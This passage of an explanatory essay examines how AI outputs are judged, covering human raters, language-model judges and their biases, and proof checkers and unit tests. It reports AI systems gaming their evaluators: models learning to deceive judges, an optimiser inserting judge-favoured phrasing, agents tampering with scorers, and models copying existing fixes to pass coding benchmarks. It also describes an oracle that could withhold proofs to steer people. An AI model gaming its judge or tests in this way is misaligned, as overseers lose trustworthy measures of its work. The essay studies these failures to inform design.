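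The distinction also affects how far one can generalise from the withdrawn update. Chandna and colleagues hold that optimising for user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in deployed products, but they think the evidence for paid raters is much weaker. That seems right, judging by experiments with trained models and human evaluators. But it doesn't show that training on paid raters' verdicts avoids the problem, because those raters can make all the mistakes that a reader without the facts can make.

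### Persuasion as the task

The experiments on ratings show what training rewards, but most used small or older models. Researchers can test how persuasive current systems can be by asking them to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

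In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of participants who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

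| Persuader | Shift towards the position, in points | AI's lead over this group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about 8 hours of preparation and could win £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

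Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

These results measure a system's capacity to change people's opinions when instructed to. The participants weren't scoring the quality of anything, and the researchers' instructions supplied the aim, so the results don't measure an incentive to persuade a judge. A system could be very good at changing minds and still have no incentive to do so if its judge checked each answer against the facts.

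The 13 points don't measure swaying either. The researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, and some participants may have changed their minds because they learned something true and relevant. Wen and colleagues could count how many people ended up wrong, but that isn't possible here because a political position has no agreed correct answer.

A report like the smooth one can win only if the system can write it, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results make it hard to count on systems lacking that skill. If volume is a large part of the advantage, a rater with three minutes and a long, well-argued answer may be worse placed than their participants, who at least had time to reply.

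## Language models as judges

A developer can use a language model as the bridge reviewer. If nobody updates the model's weights and it keeps no notes between reports, it is close to the judge who never changes, and no report can affect how it marks the next one. But it may still reward length or a confident tone, and like the human reviewer, it has no access to the inspection file.

### Tone, length and formatting

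Researchers measure such errors by changing a feature that shouldn't matter and counting how often the verdict changes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested two language models from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge read a question with two answers and chose the better one. The researchers then swapped the answers, padded one with filler, rewrote one in an emotional tone or attached an invented citation. They also sent each original prompt twice, because a judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. They subtract these changes from the total, so if a cue changes 15 verdicts in 100 and repetition changes 4, the bias is 11 percentage points.

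Swapping the answers produced biases of 37 and 21 points in the older models but at most 6 in the newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padding, whereas all five newer models penalised it. Tone and citations affected the newer models at least as much as the older ones. On a set of maths and science questions where both answers were correct but one was clearer, the newer models picked the clearer answer 94 to 98% of the time before the changes and 77 to 84% afterwards.

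Some of these reactions may be good judgment. If one answer is better only because it is clearer, an angry rewrite of it may be worse than the other answer. Filler also makes an answer worse, and a judge has good reason to distrust an invented citation. Lukassen and colleagues say that separating bias from sound reactions would require human verdicts on the same items. Their figures may therefore overstate how easily the newer models are swayed.

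The study was mainly about *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. They were more biased than the 2026 language models. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. On about a fifth of the prompts, several other cues moved the probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict. Someone who reads only the verdicts would miss these shifts, but a developer who trains a system on the probabilities would reward them.

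Formatting can strongly affect a model's verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five somewhat older models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one, ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without ties, 0.76 would mean choosing markdown 88% of the time. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five models chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Two readers are too few to establish what people in general prefer, but the gap is large.

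To test for length bias, Soumik stretched answers to nearly three times their original length. The judges' bias ranged from 0.44 in favour of the longer version (Llama 3.3 70B) to 0.12 in favour of the shorter one (Claude Sonnet 4). Because the direction of the bias depends on the judge, changing judges may also change whether training produces long or short reports.

### Does a model favour its own work?

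*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own poor answer than a similarly poor answer from another model. The comparison is needed because a judge that can't tell which answer is right will sometimes pick its own by mistake. The paper attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to this uncertainty, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*.

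Chae and colleagues designed an experiment in which the judges couldn't recognise any model's writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ideas. All ten then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Seven models gave their own selections higher average scores than the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average preference for a judge's own selections fell to 0.003 points.

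In a second experiment, the researchers told the judges whose work they were scoring, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on average than those attributed to "another language model", regardless of who had made them. When the researchers repeated this with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

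A developer can avoid the label's effect by leaving the label off. But the first experiment can't rule out a preference for familiar writing, because a list of story ideas contains no prose by the model that chose them.

### Optimising against a model judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of automatic optimisation against model judges, mostly in reviewing legal and commercial documents. In the compliance tests, an AI agent reads a contract clause, decides whether it breaks a policy, marks the offending words and explains the problem. Human reviewers had already done the same. A program compares the agent's decision and marked words with the reviewers', and a model judge decides whether the explanations agree.

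Other models try to improve the agent by rewriting its instructions, without updating any model's weights. One diagnoses the agent's failures, a second (the optimiser) proposes a small change, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the proposal. A coordinating agent applies approved changes, reruns the tests and keeps a change only if the pass rate doesn't fall.

In one case, the optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with a standard preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying faulty clauses didn't change. Wahi writes that nothing in the history of earlier changes had pointed the optimiser to those terms.

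Some of the new passes may have been deserved. In another example, a judge of this kind failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so the original 23.1% was probably too low. The score rose without the agent getting better at finding faults, but precision in finding faults doesn't measure how well the agent explains them, so the figures don't show how many of the 80% had good explanations.

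Another option is to improve the judge instead. Wahi tried this with a different judge, which rated code quality from 1 to 5. It had given a service 4 for robustness, although the service had a memory leak that would crash it under sustained load and a human expert gave it 1. In the first of six rounds, the judge used its original instructions and matched the reference score on 46.3% of 54 code repositories. In the next four rounds, Wahi tried tighter definitions, limits on the score for known faults and extra checking steps, but agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the sixth round, the judge had to give its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%.

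The rise from the first round to the last amounts to three more matches across 54 repositories. Engineers scored only 15 of the repositories, and a model tuned to imitate them scored the rest. All the models came from one family, and each result comes from a single run. This is weak evidence about how well judges can be improved in general, and it doesn't show whether the same changes would have removed the contract judge's bias toward certain terms. But it gives developers little reason to expect that clearer instructions will be enough.

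Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard for a good output and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. The smaller judges agreed well with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary outputs. The researchers then trained other models on the smaller judges' scores and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. When the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, their scores kept rising during training while those from gpt-oss-120b began to fall.

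Whether a system exploits a weakness in its judge also depends on what the system tends to write. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the rate at which a model produces a given kind of wrong answer by the rate at which the judge accepts it. If a model produces one kind 3% of the time and the judge accepts it 20% of the time, 0.6% of all the model's answers are wrong answers of that kind that pass. If it produces another kind 1% of the time and the judge accepts it half the time, the figure is only 0.5%. In 12 main training runs where a model came to exploit its judge, the weakness it exploited first always had the highest product. The acceptance rate alone identified that weakness in only 6.

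Ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to which judges would be exploited. Of two judges tested against the same starting models, the more accurate one (98% against 93%) was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one. However, Lyu and colleagues had taught their small models to produce the wrong answers occasionally. Models without that preparation didn't exploit the judge within 300 training steps. A judge's weakness can therefore stay harmless for some time if the system rarely produces answers that exploit it.

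People can also attack a model judge deliberately, with text designed to get a score it doesn't deserve.

### When somebody argues with the judge

A judge may also have to defend its verdict. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested how eight language models handle the same disagreement in a conversation and in a neutral comparison. The models first answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic. Kim and Khashabi then paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. About half of the original answers were correct, and whenever the original was wrong, the conflicting answer was right.

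In the conversation, a user challenged the model with the conflicting answer. In the neutral comparison, the model saw both answers together and chose the more accurate one.

| How the model met the conflicting answer | Switched to it | Lead of justified over unjustified switching, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral comparison | 43.6% | 24.6 |
| User's challenge with full reasoning | 56.1% | 21.1 |
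| User's bare claim, "The answer should be ..." | 84.5% | 17.1 |

The last column shows how much more often models gave up a wrong answer than a right one. This difference matters because a model that switches often may simply be correcting many mistakes. By this measure, the full challenge was only a little worse than the neutral comparison, as models gave up both right and wrong answers more often. The bare claim was more harmful, since it made models abandon 75.7% of their correct answers.

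GPT-4o mini was an exception and switched more often in the neutral comparison than after a full challenge. Wording also had a large effect. When a more formal message asked the models to assess the same bare answer, they switched only 24.1% of the time. That message also told them to consider their earlier analysis, so tone may not explain the whole difference. The study used scripted users and models that are now old.

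Letting a vendor's system contest the mark on a bridge report puts a model judge in the weaker of these positions. Kim and Khashabi suggest starting a new session and presenting the dispute as an evaluation. The vendor's objection can then still inform the judge, which no longer has to agree or disagree with somebody talking to it.

### A human reviewer and a model reviewer

Model judges are fairly consistent. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the 2026 language models repeated 91 to 98% of their verdicts on varied user questions, and six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7%. Human raters get tired, and they often disagree with each other, as the evaluators did in Wen and colleagues' programming pilot. Consistency makes it easier to compare two vendors fairly, but it also makes a judge's errors easier for a model to learn in training. A preference for headings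 that appears in every verdict pushes training in the same direction each time, whereas errors that vary from one rater to the next partly cancel out.

A model judge will read any number of versions of the same report. A human reviewer would eventually object, or at least remember the earlier versions, and her time costs money. A thousand verdicts cost between 2 and 20 US cents from the typed decision models, and about 7 dollars at most from the 2026 language models. A submitter can also exploit a judge's inconsistency by retrying. If the judge passes a bad report by chance 5% of the time, somebody who submits it 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one pass.

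Retries also help a system learn what the judge will accept. Wahi let the optimiser revise a rejected proposal up to three times, with access to the Teacher's objections to earlier drafts. Wahi acknowledges that a proposal accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may just suit this Teacher better. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring how agents adapt to their evaluators, makes the more general point that an evaluator's good calibration before deployment doesn't prevent an agent from adapting to it through repeated interaction.

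The system and a model judge may also have the same blind spots, since they were often trained on similar data. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that functioned similarly to them, though it warns that differences in quality can look like favouritism. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared model and human ratings of the same outputs. The model ratings tended to agree with the rated models' descriptions of themselves, while the human ratings didn't.

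This makes a second model judge less useful as a check than it seems. Lukassen and colleagues found that the typed decision models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. An experiment by Liu and colleagues is more worrying. They trained models against judges that reasoned before scoring, and gpt-oss-120b gave the trained models high marks. But when the researchers read the outputs, they saw that the models had learned to deceive the judges. On a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, one small model trained this way beat a much stronger model's answers about 90% of the time.

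Human reviewers share blind spots too, and even a large group cannot see readings that the report leaves out. But a person is less likely than a similar model to make the same mistakes as the system, so a human and a model together can be more useful than two judges of the same kind.

### How a frozen judge can change

A human reviewer inevitably remembers some of what she reads, but a frozen model's earlier work affects its later verdicts only if somebody sets it up that way. Developers have practical reasons to do this.

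A judged output can influence later verdicts most directly through the judge's memory. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that work through several steps, including some that store lessons from earlier evaluations, such as lists of common failures or templates for criticism, and consult them in later cases. It also describes judges that keep profiles of particular users' preferences. Such notes can make verdicts more consistent. But if a smoothly written bridge report leads the judge to note that missing readings are routine, the next report with missing readings will benefit, even if a different system wrote it.

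Retraining can have the same effect without any notes. If a developer retrains the judge on reports it has already scored and treats its old marks as correct, the smooth report becomes an example of work that deserves an 8, which reinforces the error. If the developer then keeps training the system against the updated judge, the system's outputs help shape the standard for its future outputs. New marks from people with the inspection file could correct the error.

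Tools give an output more ways to influence its judge. A judge that can look up facts may catch the missing readings, but if it can also write files, a misleading report may lead it to change its own notes or the record of scores. Those changes remain in the files even though the judge's weights stay frozen.

Wahi therefore gave the Teacher no tools and no memory from one round to the next. The coordinating agent stores all lasting information in the evolving instructions and a scorecard, both of which people can read. This doesn't make the Teacher's verdicts reliable. It approved six changes that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the coordinating agent had to reverse them.

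## Proof checkers and unit tests as judges without minds

Some judges consist entirely of fixed rules, like the one Wahi's coordinating agent followed when it reversed the Teacher's mistakes. These *mechanical verifiers* are programs that accept or reject an output, such as the proof checkers mathematicians use and the test suites programmers use.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker needs the theorem and the proof in a formal language, where every symbol has exactly one meaning. In Lean, a widely used formal language, a proof is an object that a program can inspect, like a number or a list.

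Lean can check a proof that if P implies Q, and Q implies R, then P implies R. It represents a proof that P implies Q as a function $f$ that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that Q implies R is a similar function $g$. Given a proof $p$ of P, the expression $g(f(p))$ is then a proof of R. To verify this, Lean checks that $p$ is a proof of P, which is the input $f$ takes, so $f(p)$ is a proof of Q. The function $g$ takes a proof of Q, so the whole expression is a proof of R. If the author had written $f(g(p))$ by mistake, the check would fail at $g(p)$, because $g$ takes a proof of Q and $p$ is a proof of P.

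The *kernel* is the part of the software that makes these checks. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* put Lean's kernel at a couple of thousand lines of code. Nobody has to trust the much larger body of software around it. A language model can propose steps and a search program can decide which to try next, but the kernel checks the finished proof again from the beginning. Mistakes in the other software can waste time, but they can't get a false theorem past a sound kernel.

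Proofs are hard to find and easy to check, so developers can also use the kernel's result as a training reward. A proof is then a judged output, like the bridge report, but no reader has to form an impression of it.

Length is much less of an obstacle for a proof checker's kernel than for a person, because the kernel applies the same rules to every line, while a tired referee might skim the last chapter of a long proof. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) describes a computer-generated proof from 2016 that takes up about 200 terabytes and needs about two days of checking on a computing cluster.

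### How a test suite works

A unit test runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer somebody wrote beforehand. A test suite is a collection of such tests, and a program usually has to pass all of them.

Suppose an AI system writes a program that averages the corrosion readings from a bridge. One test supplies readings of 3, 4 and 5 millimetres and expects 4. Another supplies eight readings of 2 and expects 2. The program counts missing readings as zero, so for a bridge with six readings of 4 millimetres and two missing ones, it reports an average of 3 instead of 4. It still passes the whole suite because no test includes a missing reading.

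Adding a test for blanks would still leave other inputs untested. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. A proof that the function is correct covers every pair, which is the main reason proofs are the stronger check.

### No opinion to change

A report can sway the bridge reviewer by changing what she believes about the bridge, but a proof checker's kernel has no beliefs to change. It compares expressions with rules, and it doesn't receive the comments beside a proof, however confident they are. It also carries nothing over from one proof to the next, so a long series of proofs can't make it less strict. The same is true of a test suite that compares numbers.

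An output can still get a wrong verdict by triggering a bug. Yu and Jia mention a bug in the kernel of Coq, another proof assistant, which briefly let people certify false theorems in the early 2010s. The compiler, the operating system and the processor could have faults too. Developers can reduce this risk by checking each proof with a second kernel that other people wrote, since a false proof would then have to get past both.

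Test suites are more open to tampering than proof kernels, because a kernel only reads a proof, whereas a suite has to run the program it judges. If developers run the suite and the program on one computer without a barrier between them, the program may be able to change its own result. This is a practical concern with current systems, since many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were looking for ways to trick or alter an automatic scorer.

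### The provability oracle

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considered an extreme case of a judge without a mind in a dialogue between two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice initially hopes, much as Karnofsky did, that an AI that only answers questions would be safe. Bob replies that this is true only if its builders can give it no goal except answering questions, which is hard to define. He adds that a safer system may also be less useful, and that the comparison has to include both safety and usefulness.

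Alice keeps adding restrictions, and Bob objects each time. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs the AI inside several layers of simulation, tells it nothing about its hardware or about humans, and limits its answers to a few bits sent at fixed times. When she suggests using those bits to ask which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI, Bob answers that a system with the wrong goals could pick the policy that leads to another hostile AI.

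Her last proposal is the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. People choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. The AI produces a proof, and a verifier reads it and outputs 1 or 0. Thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this complete system might work.

Whether the theorem follows from the axioms was settled before the AI wrote anything. If it doesn't follow, no output can make a sound verifier return a 1. Any flattery or instructions hidden in the proof reach only a program that ignores them and is about to be destroyed. The AI can't choose between two answers that people would believe, as it could with the question about policies. It can only support a true answer or fail to.

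The AI can still choose to fail, however. A 0 could mean that the theorem has no proof, that the AI couldn't find one or that it withheld one. An AI that wanted to influence its users could affect which projects they pursue by choosing which theorems to prove. If people could see how long the AI took, the delay would also give them information. These means of influence are much weaker than free text, but they explain why Bob says only that the system might work.

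His second verdict is that the oracle is useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question about prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that will save the world. She replies that the oracle could advance mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob accepts that it might put some fields decades ahead, but he thinks it would advance his own, the mathematics of making AI safe, by a week or a month, because researchers there almost never know exactly which theorem they want to prove and spend most of their effort thinking up the theorems.

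Alice then asks whether the oracle could also suggest theorems. Bob says this would make it useful to his field but also unsafe, because it would again have a rich channel and could use its suggestions to influence how people design later AIs.

### Was the oracle useless?

In 2026, AI systems began to produce enough proofs to test part of this. Quartz (2026) reported that in August OpenAI announced solutions by its Astra model to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. The Lean versions contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in a Lean proof. A month later, OpenAI announced an answer to the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI's agents took about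 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to put it into Lean and check it.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

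Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean version.

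Alice was therefore right that such a system could do a lot for mathematics. A system that only proves theorems people have already stated would have been worth building. Even a single bit of information can be valuable. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Researchers had long taken the hypothesis for granted, so if the disproof holds, they would learn from a bare "false" which of their conclusions to reconsider, though they wouldn't get a faster algorithm from it.

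But Bob doubted that the oracle would help with the problem he cared about, not that mathematics would benefit. Several hundred results in number theory or geometry don't bear on that doubt. OpenAI's systems also aren't provability oracles, since they produce papers that people read. Much of what mathematicians hope to learn is in the arguments, which Alice's thermite would destroy.

The models may also be choosing some of the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, AI is starting to do the part of the work that Bob considered most important, but through the kind of channel he thought dangerous. So "useless" was too strong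 for mathematics, but his claim about AI safety research is still untested.

### The specification gap

Alice's oracle requires people to write down the theorem first. The kernel can certify that a proof establishes the written statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what its author meant. The *specification gap* is this difference between what a verifier checks and what its users wanted.

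*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a small example. Someone who wants to prove that every prime number greater than 2 is odd could write a formal statement that covers every such prime. But Lean will also accept a proof that if $p$ is prime and $p = 4$, then $p$ is odd. Since 4 isn't prime, no number meets both conditions, so the theorem would be true whatever its conclusion. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that primes greater than 2 are odd.

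A statement can also go wrong because an assumption makes it weaker than the author claims, or because a definition differs from the usual one. In Lean's main mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero, so that division always returns a number. Lean therefore accepts a proof that some number $x$ satisfies $1/x = 0$, namely $x = 0$. A mathematician who didn't know this convention would think the statement was false.

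Such mistakes matter more when an AI system also writes the statements. The lecture notes mention one project that had a model translate 1.64 million problems into Lean. If only 1% of those translations got the meaning wrong, there would be more than 16,000 wrong statements, and a prover could earn full marks for each one it proved. Training on those marks might favour the wrong statements, since an empty theorem is usually easier to prove than the one it replaced.

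If people write the formal statement themselves, the system can't choose an easy one, but somebody still has to check it. A second model can translate the statement back into ordinary language for comparison with the original. This helps catch obvious slips, but a reader or a model still has to make the comparison. A mathematician may need a few minutes to check a short statement in familiar terms. Checking the specification of a bank's payment system could take months, and few people could say whether it was complete.

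### Reading the proof

People come back into the process when they also read the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how the Lean version of a proof can differ from the version people read. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a written argument that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The theorem is true because the expression equals $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, but the written argument wrongly factored it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives $-1$ at $x = 0$ where the correct value is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, and the kernel accepted it even though the written argument was wrong.

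They found larger mismatches in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. One step in the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than the result involves. The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean version differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is as secure as the kernel and the formal statement, but the paper needs ordinary peer review.

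Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That result concerns the worst case, so people can still compare a particular paper with a particular Lean file, as the researchers did. When they asked ChatGPT about the first mismatch, it reported the missing derivative in less than four minutes, although they had hinted in their question that something was wrong.

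Because of the mismatch, a mechanical check can itself sway a reader. A reader who learns that a result has passed Lean may become more confident in the individual steps of the paper's proof. If she then learned that the Lean proof takes a different route, she would stay confident in the theorem but become less confident in the steps. By the test for swaying, the confidence she would lose was undeserved, even though everything she had heard about Lean was true.

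Some of the October papers are hard to read. A mathematician at Monash University wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kernels can check proofs faster than people can read them, so people have to choose which to read, and they will probably rely on titles, abstracts and the company's reputation.

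### Tests miss more than proofs do

Most paid programming relies on tests, and AI developers have found many of those tests unreliable. SWE-bench Verified is a set of tasks from real software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and a test suite checks whether the change works. OpenAI helped create the set in 2024 and make it a standard measure of coding ability.

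OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Those tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that roughly 5 to 10% of the tasks were invalid, and said the figure depends on how strict the assessment is.

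OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. Later in the year it also audited that set, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the faulty tasks as too strict, too vague or misleading.

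A test that is too strict makes a system look worse than it is. When developers train on such tests, they also reward guessing what the test's author had in mind. Suppose a test requires a function to have a particular name that the task never mentions. A worse solution with that name would then pass while a better one with another name failed. Over many tasks, training would favour systems that are good at predicting the test writers' preferences, even though the program that runs the tests has no preferences itself.

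Tests can also be too lenient. Epoch AI notes that code may pass all the tests and still add bugs that none of them covers. A correct solution also doesn't show that the system worked it out. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied the solutions from the projects' records.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 in its strongest setting had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of the tasks it solved, according to the blog of the software company Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked the ways of finding fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. These figures are second-hand, and Cursor also sells a competing model.

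If the figures are right, the model had retrieved the fix for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 percentage points when it couldn't do so. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks without the retrieved fix. So a system that cheats on a test may still have the ability being tested, but its score is a poor measure of that ability.

METR ran into a similar problem when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a decision about what should count as success, which people have to make even if an automatic scorer applies it.

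Formal proofs leave less room for this disagreement. If the theorem is the right one and the kernel is sound, a copied proof is as valid as an original one. How the system got its answer matters more with tests, because passing them is only evidence that the program will work elsewhere, and that evidence is much weaker if the system wrote the program to pass the tests.

### How much paid work can a program judge?

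Some people hope to extend proof checking well beyond mathematics. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose *proof-carrying output*, in which an AI system attaches a machine-checkable proof to its answer. An authority first publishes a rule $\varphi$ that a program can always decide. For signed inputs $x$ and an answer $y$, the answer complies exactly when

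$$\varphi(x, y) = 1$$

Before acting on the answer, the user commits to a record of the query, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker. This goes into a ledger that people can add to but not alter. An auditor can later see what the system produced and which checker accepted it. Avni and colleagues built examples for calculating taxes, checking that a self-driving vehicle complied with its rules and making recommendations more transparent.

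A roads department could use the same approach for part of the bridge report. The signed input would be the inspection file, with a place for each of the eight corrosion readings. The rule could require the load calculation to follow from the readings and the report to state how many are missing, so the smooth report would fail despite its good writing.

But this works only because someone anticipated missing readings when writing the rule. Avni and colleagues exclude free prose from their method, as well as whether the inputs are authentic and the rule is correct. A program couldn't check whether an inspector had invented a reading, or whether replacing the bearing was the best use of the department's money.

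| Work | What a program can settle | What people still have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of a stated theorem | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the statement is right and worth proving |
| Tax return | Whether the tax follows from the declared figures | Whether the figures are true |
| Change to a program | Whether it passes the tests | Behaviour that no test covers, and whether others can maintain the code |
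| Bridge report | Calculations, and whether required facts appear | The recommendation, and the quality of the inspection |
| Advice, essay or plan | Length, format and whether cited works exist | Nearly everything else |

Nobody seems to have measured how much paid work falls into each group, so any overall figure is a guess. Jobs in computing and mathematics make up only a few per cent of employment in rich countries, and much of that work is finding out what to build. Work that a program could judge almost completely is therefore probably no more than 1 or 2% of the total. Work with a substantial checkable part, such as accounting, engineering calculations and routine programming, might be five to ten times as much. AI systems do a great deal of programming, so the checkable share of their work is probably larger.

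Those shares could grow if AI makes formal specifications easier to write. A company might then ask for a proof that its payment software never loses a transaction, instead of only testing the software as it does today. Advice and plans would change less, because the hard part is defining what makes them good.

### Does a mechanical judge make the objective output-directed?

A proof acts on the computer that checks it, but it can get a better verdict only by being valid, provided that the statement is fixed, the checker's kernel is sound, and nobody can interfere with the kernel. Validity is a property of the text, so replacing the kernel with another sound one that uses the same rules would not change the verdict.

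Test suites are a harder case, because two suites can give different results for the same program without either having a bug, for example when only one includes a blank reading. Still, whether a program passes a particular suite is a fact about the program, so passing it is an output-directed objective. It's a poor substitute for what the users wanted, because the program that counts blanks as zero meets it perfectly when the suite has no blank reading.

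Advertisements that sway a frozen model of buyers are likely to sway real buyers too, but a program that exploits a gap in a test suite gains no similar power to persuade people. It may give an engineer the wrong average and lead her to a bad decision. However, training rewarded the wrong average only because no test caught it, and the engineer's beliefs did not affect the score.

Both answers assume that the recorded verdict is the one the rules would give. If the system can reach the file that stores the verdict, or exploit a bug in the checker, its score also depends on the state of a machine. To that extent, the objective is world-directed even though no person is involved. Developers can limit this by running the checker on a separate computer and giving the system no access to it, which is easier for proofs than for programs.

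The objective changes again if a person judges the outputs that have passed. Suppose OpenAI trained its next model on which of the 722 manuscripts mathematicians chose to read. An abstract that exaggerated the importance of a result would earn a higher score, even if every line of the proof were valid.

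## Designs that stop the score from rewarding influence

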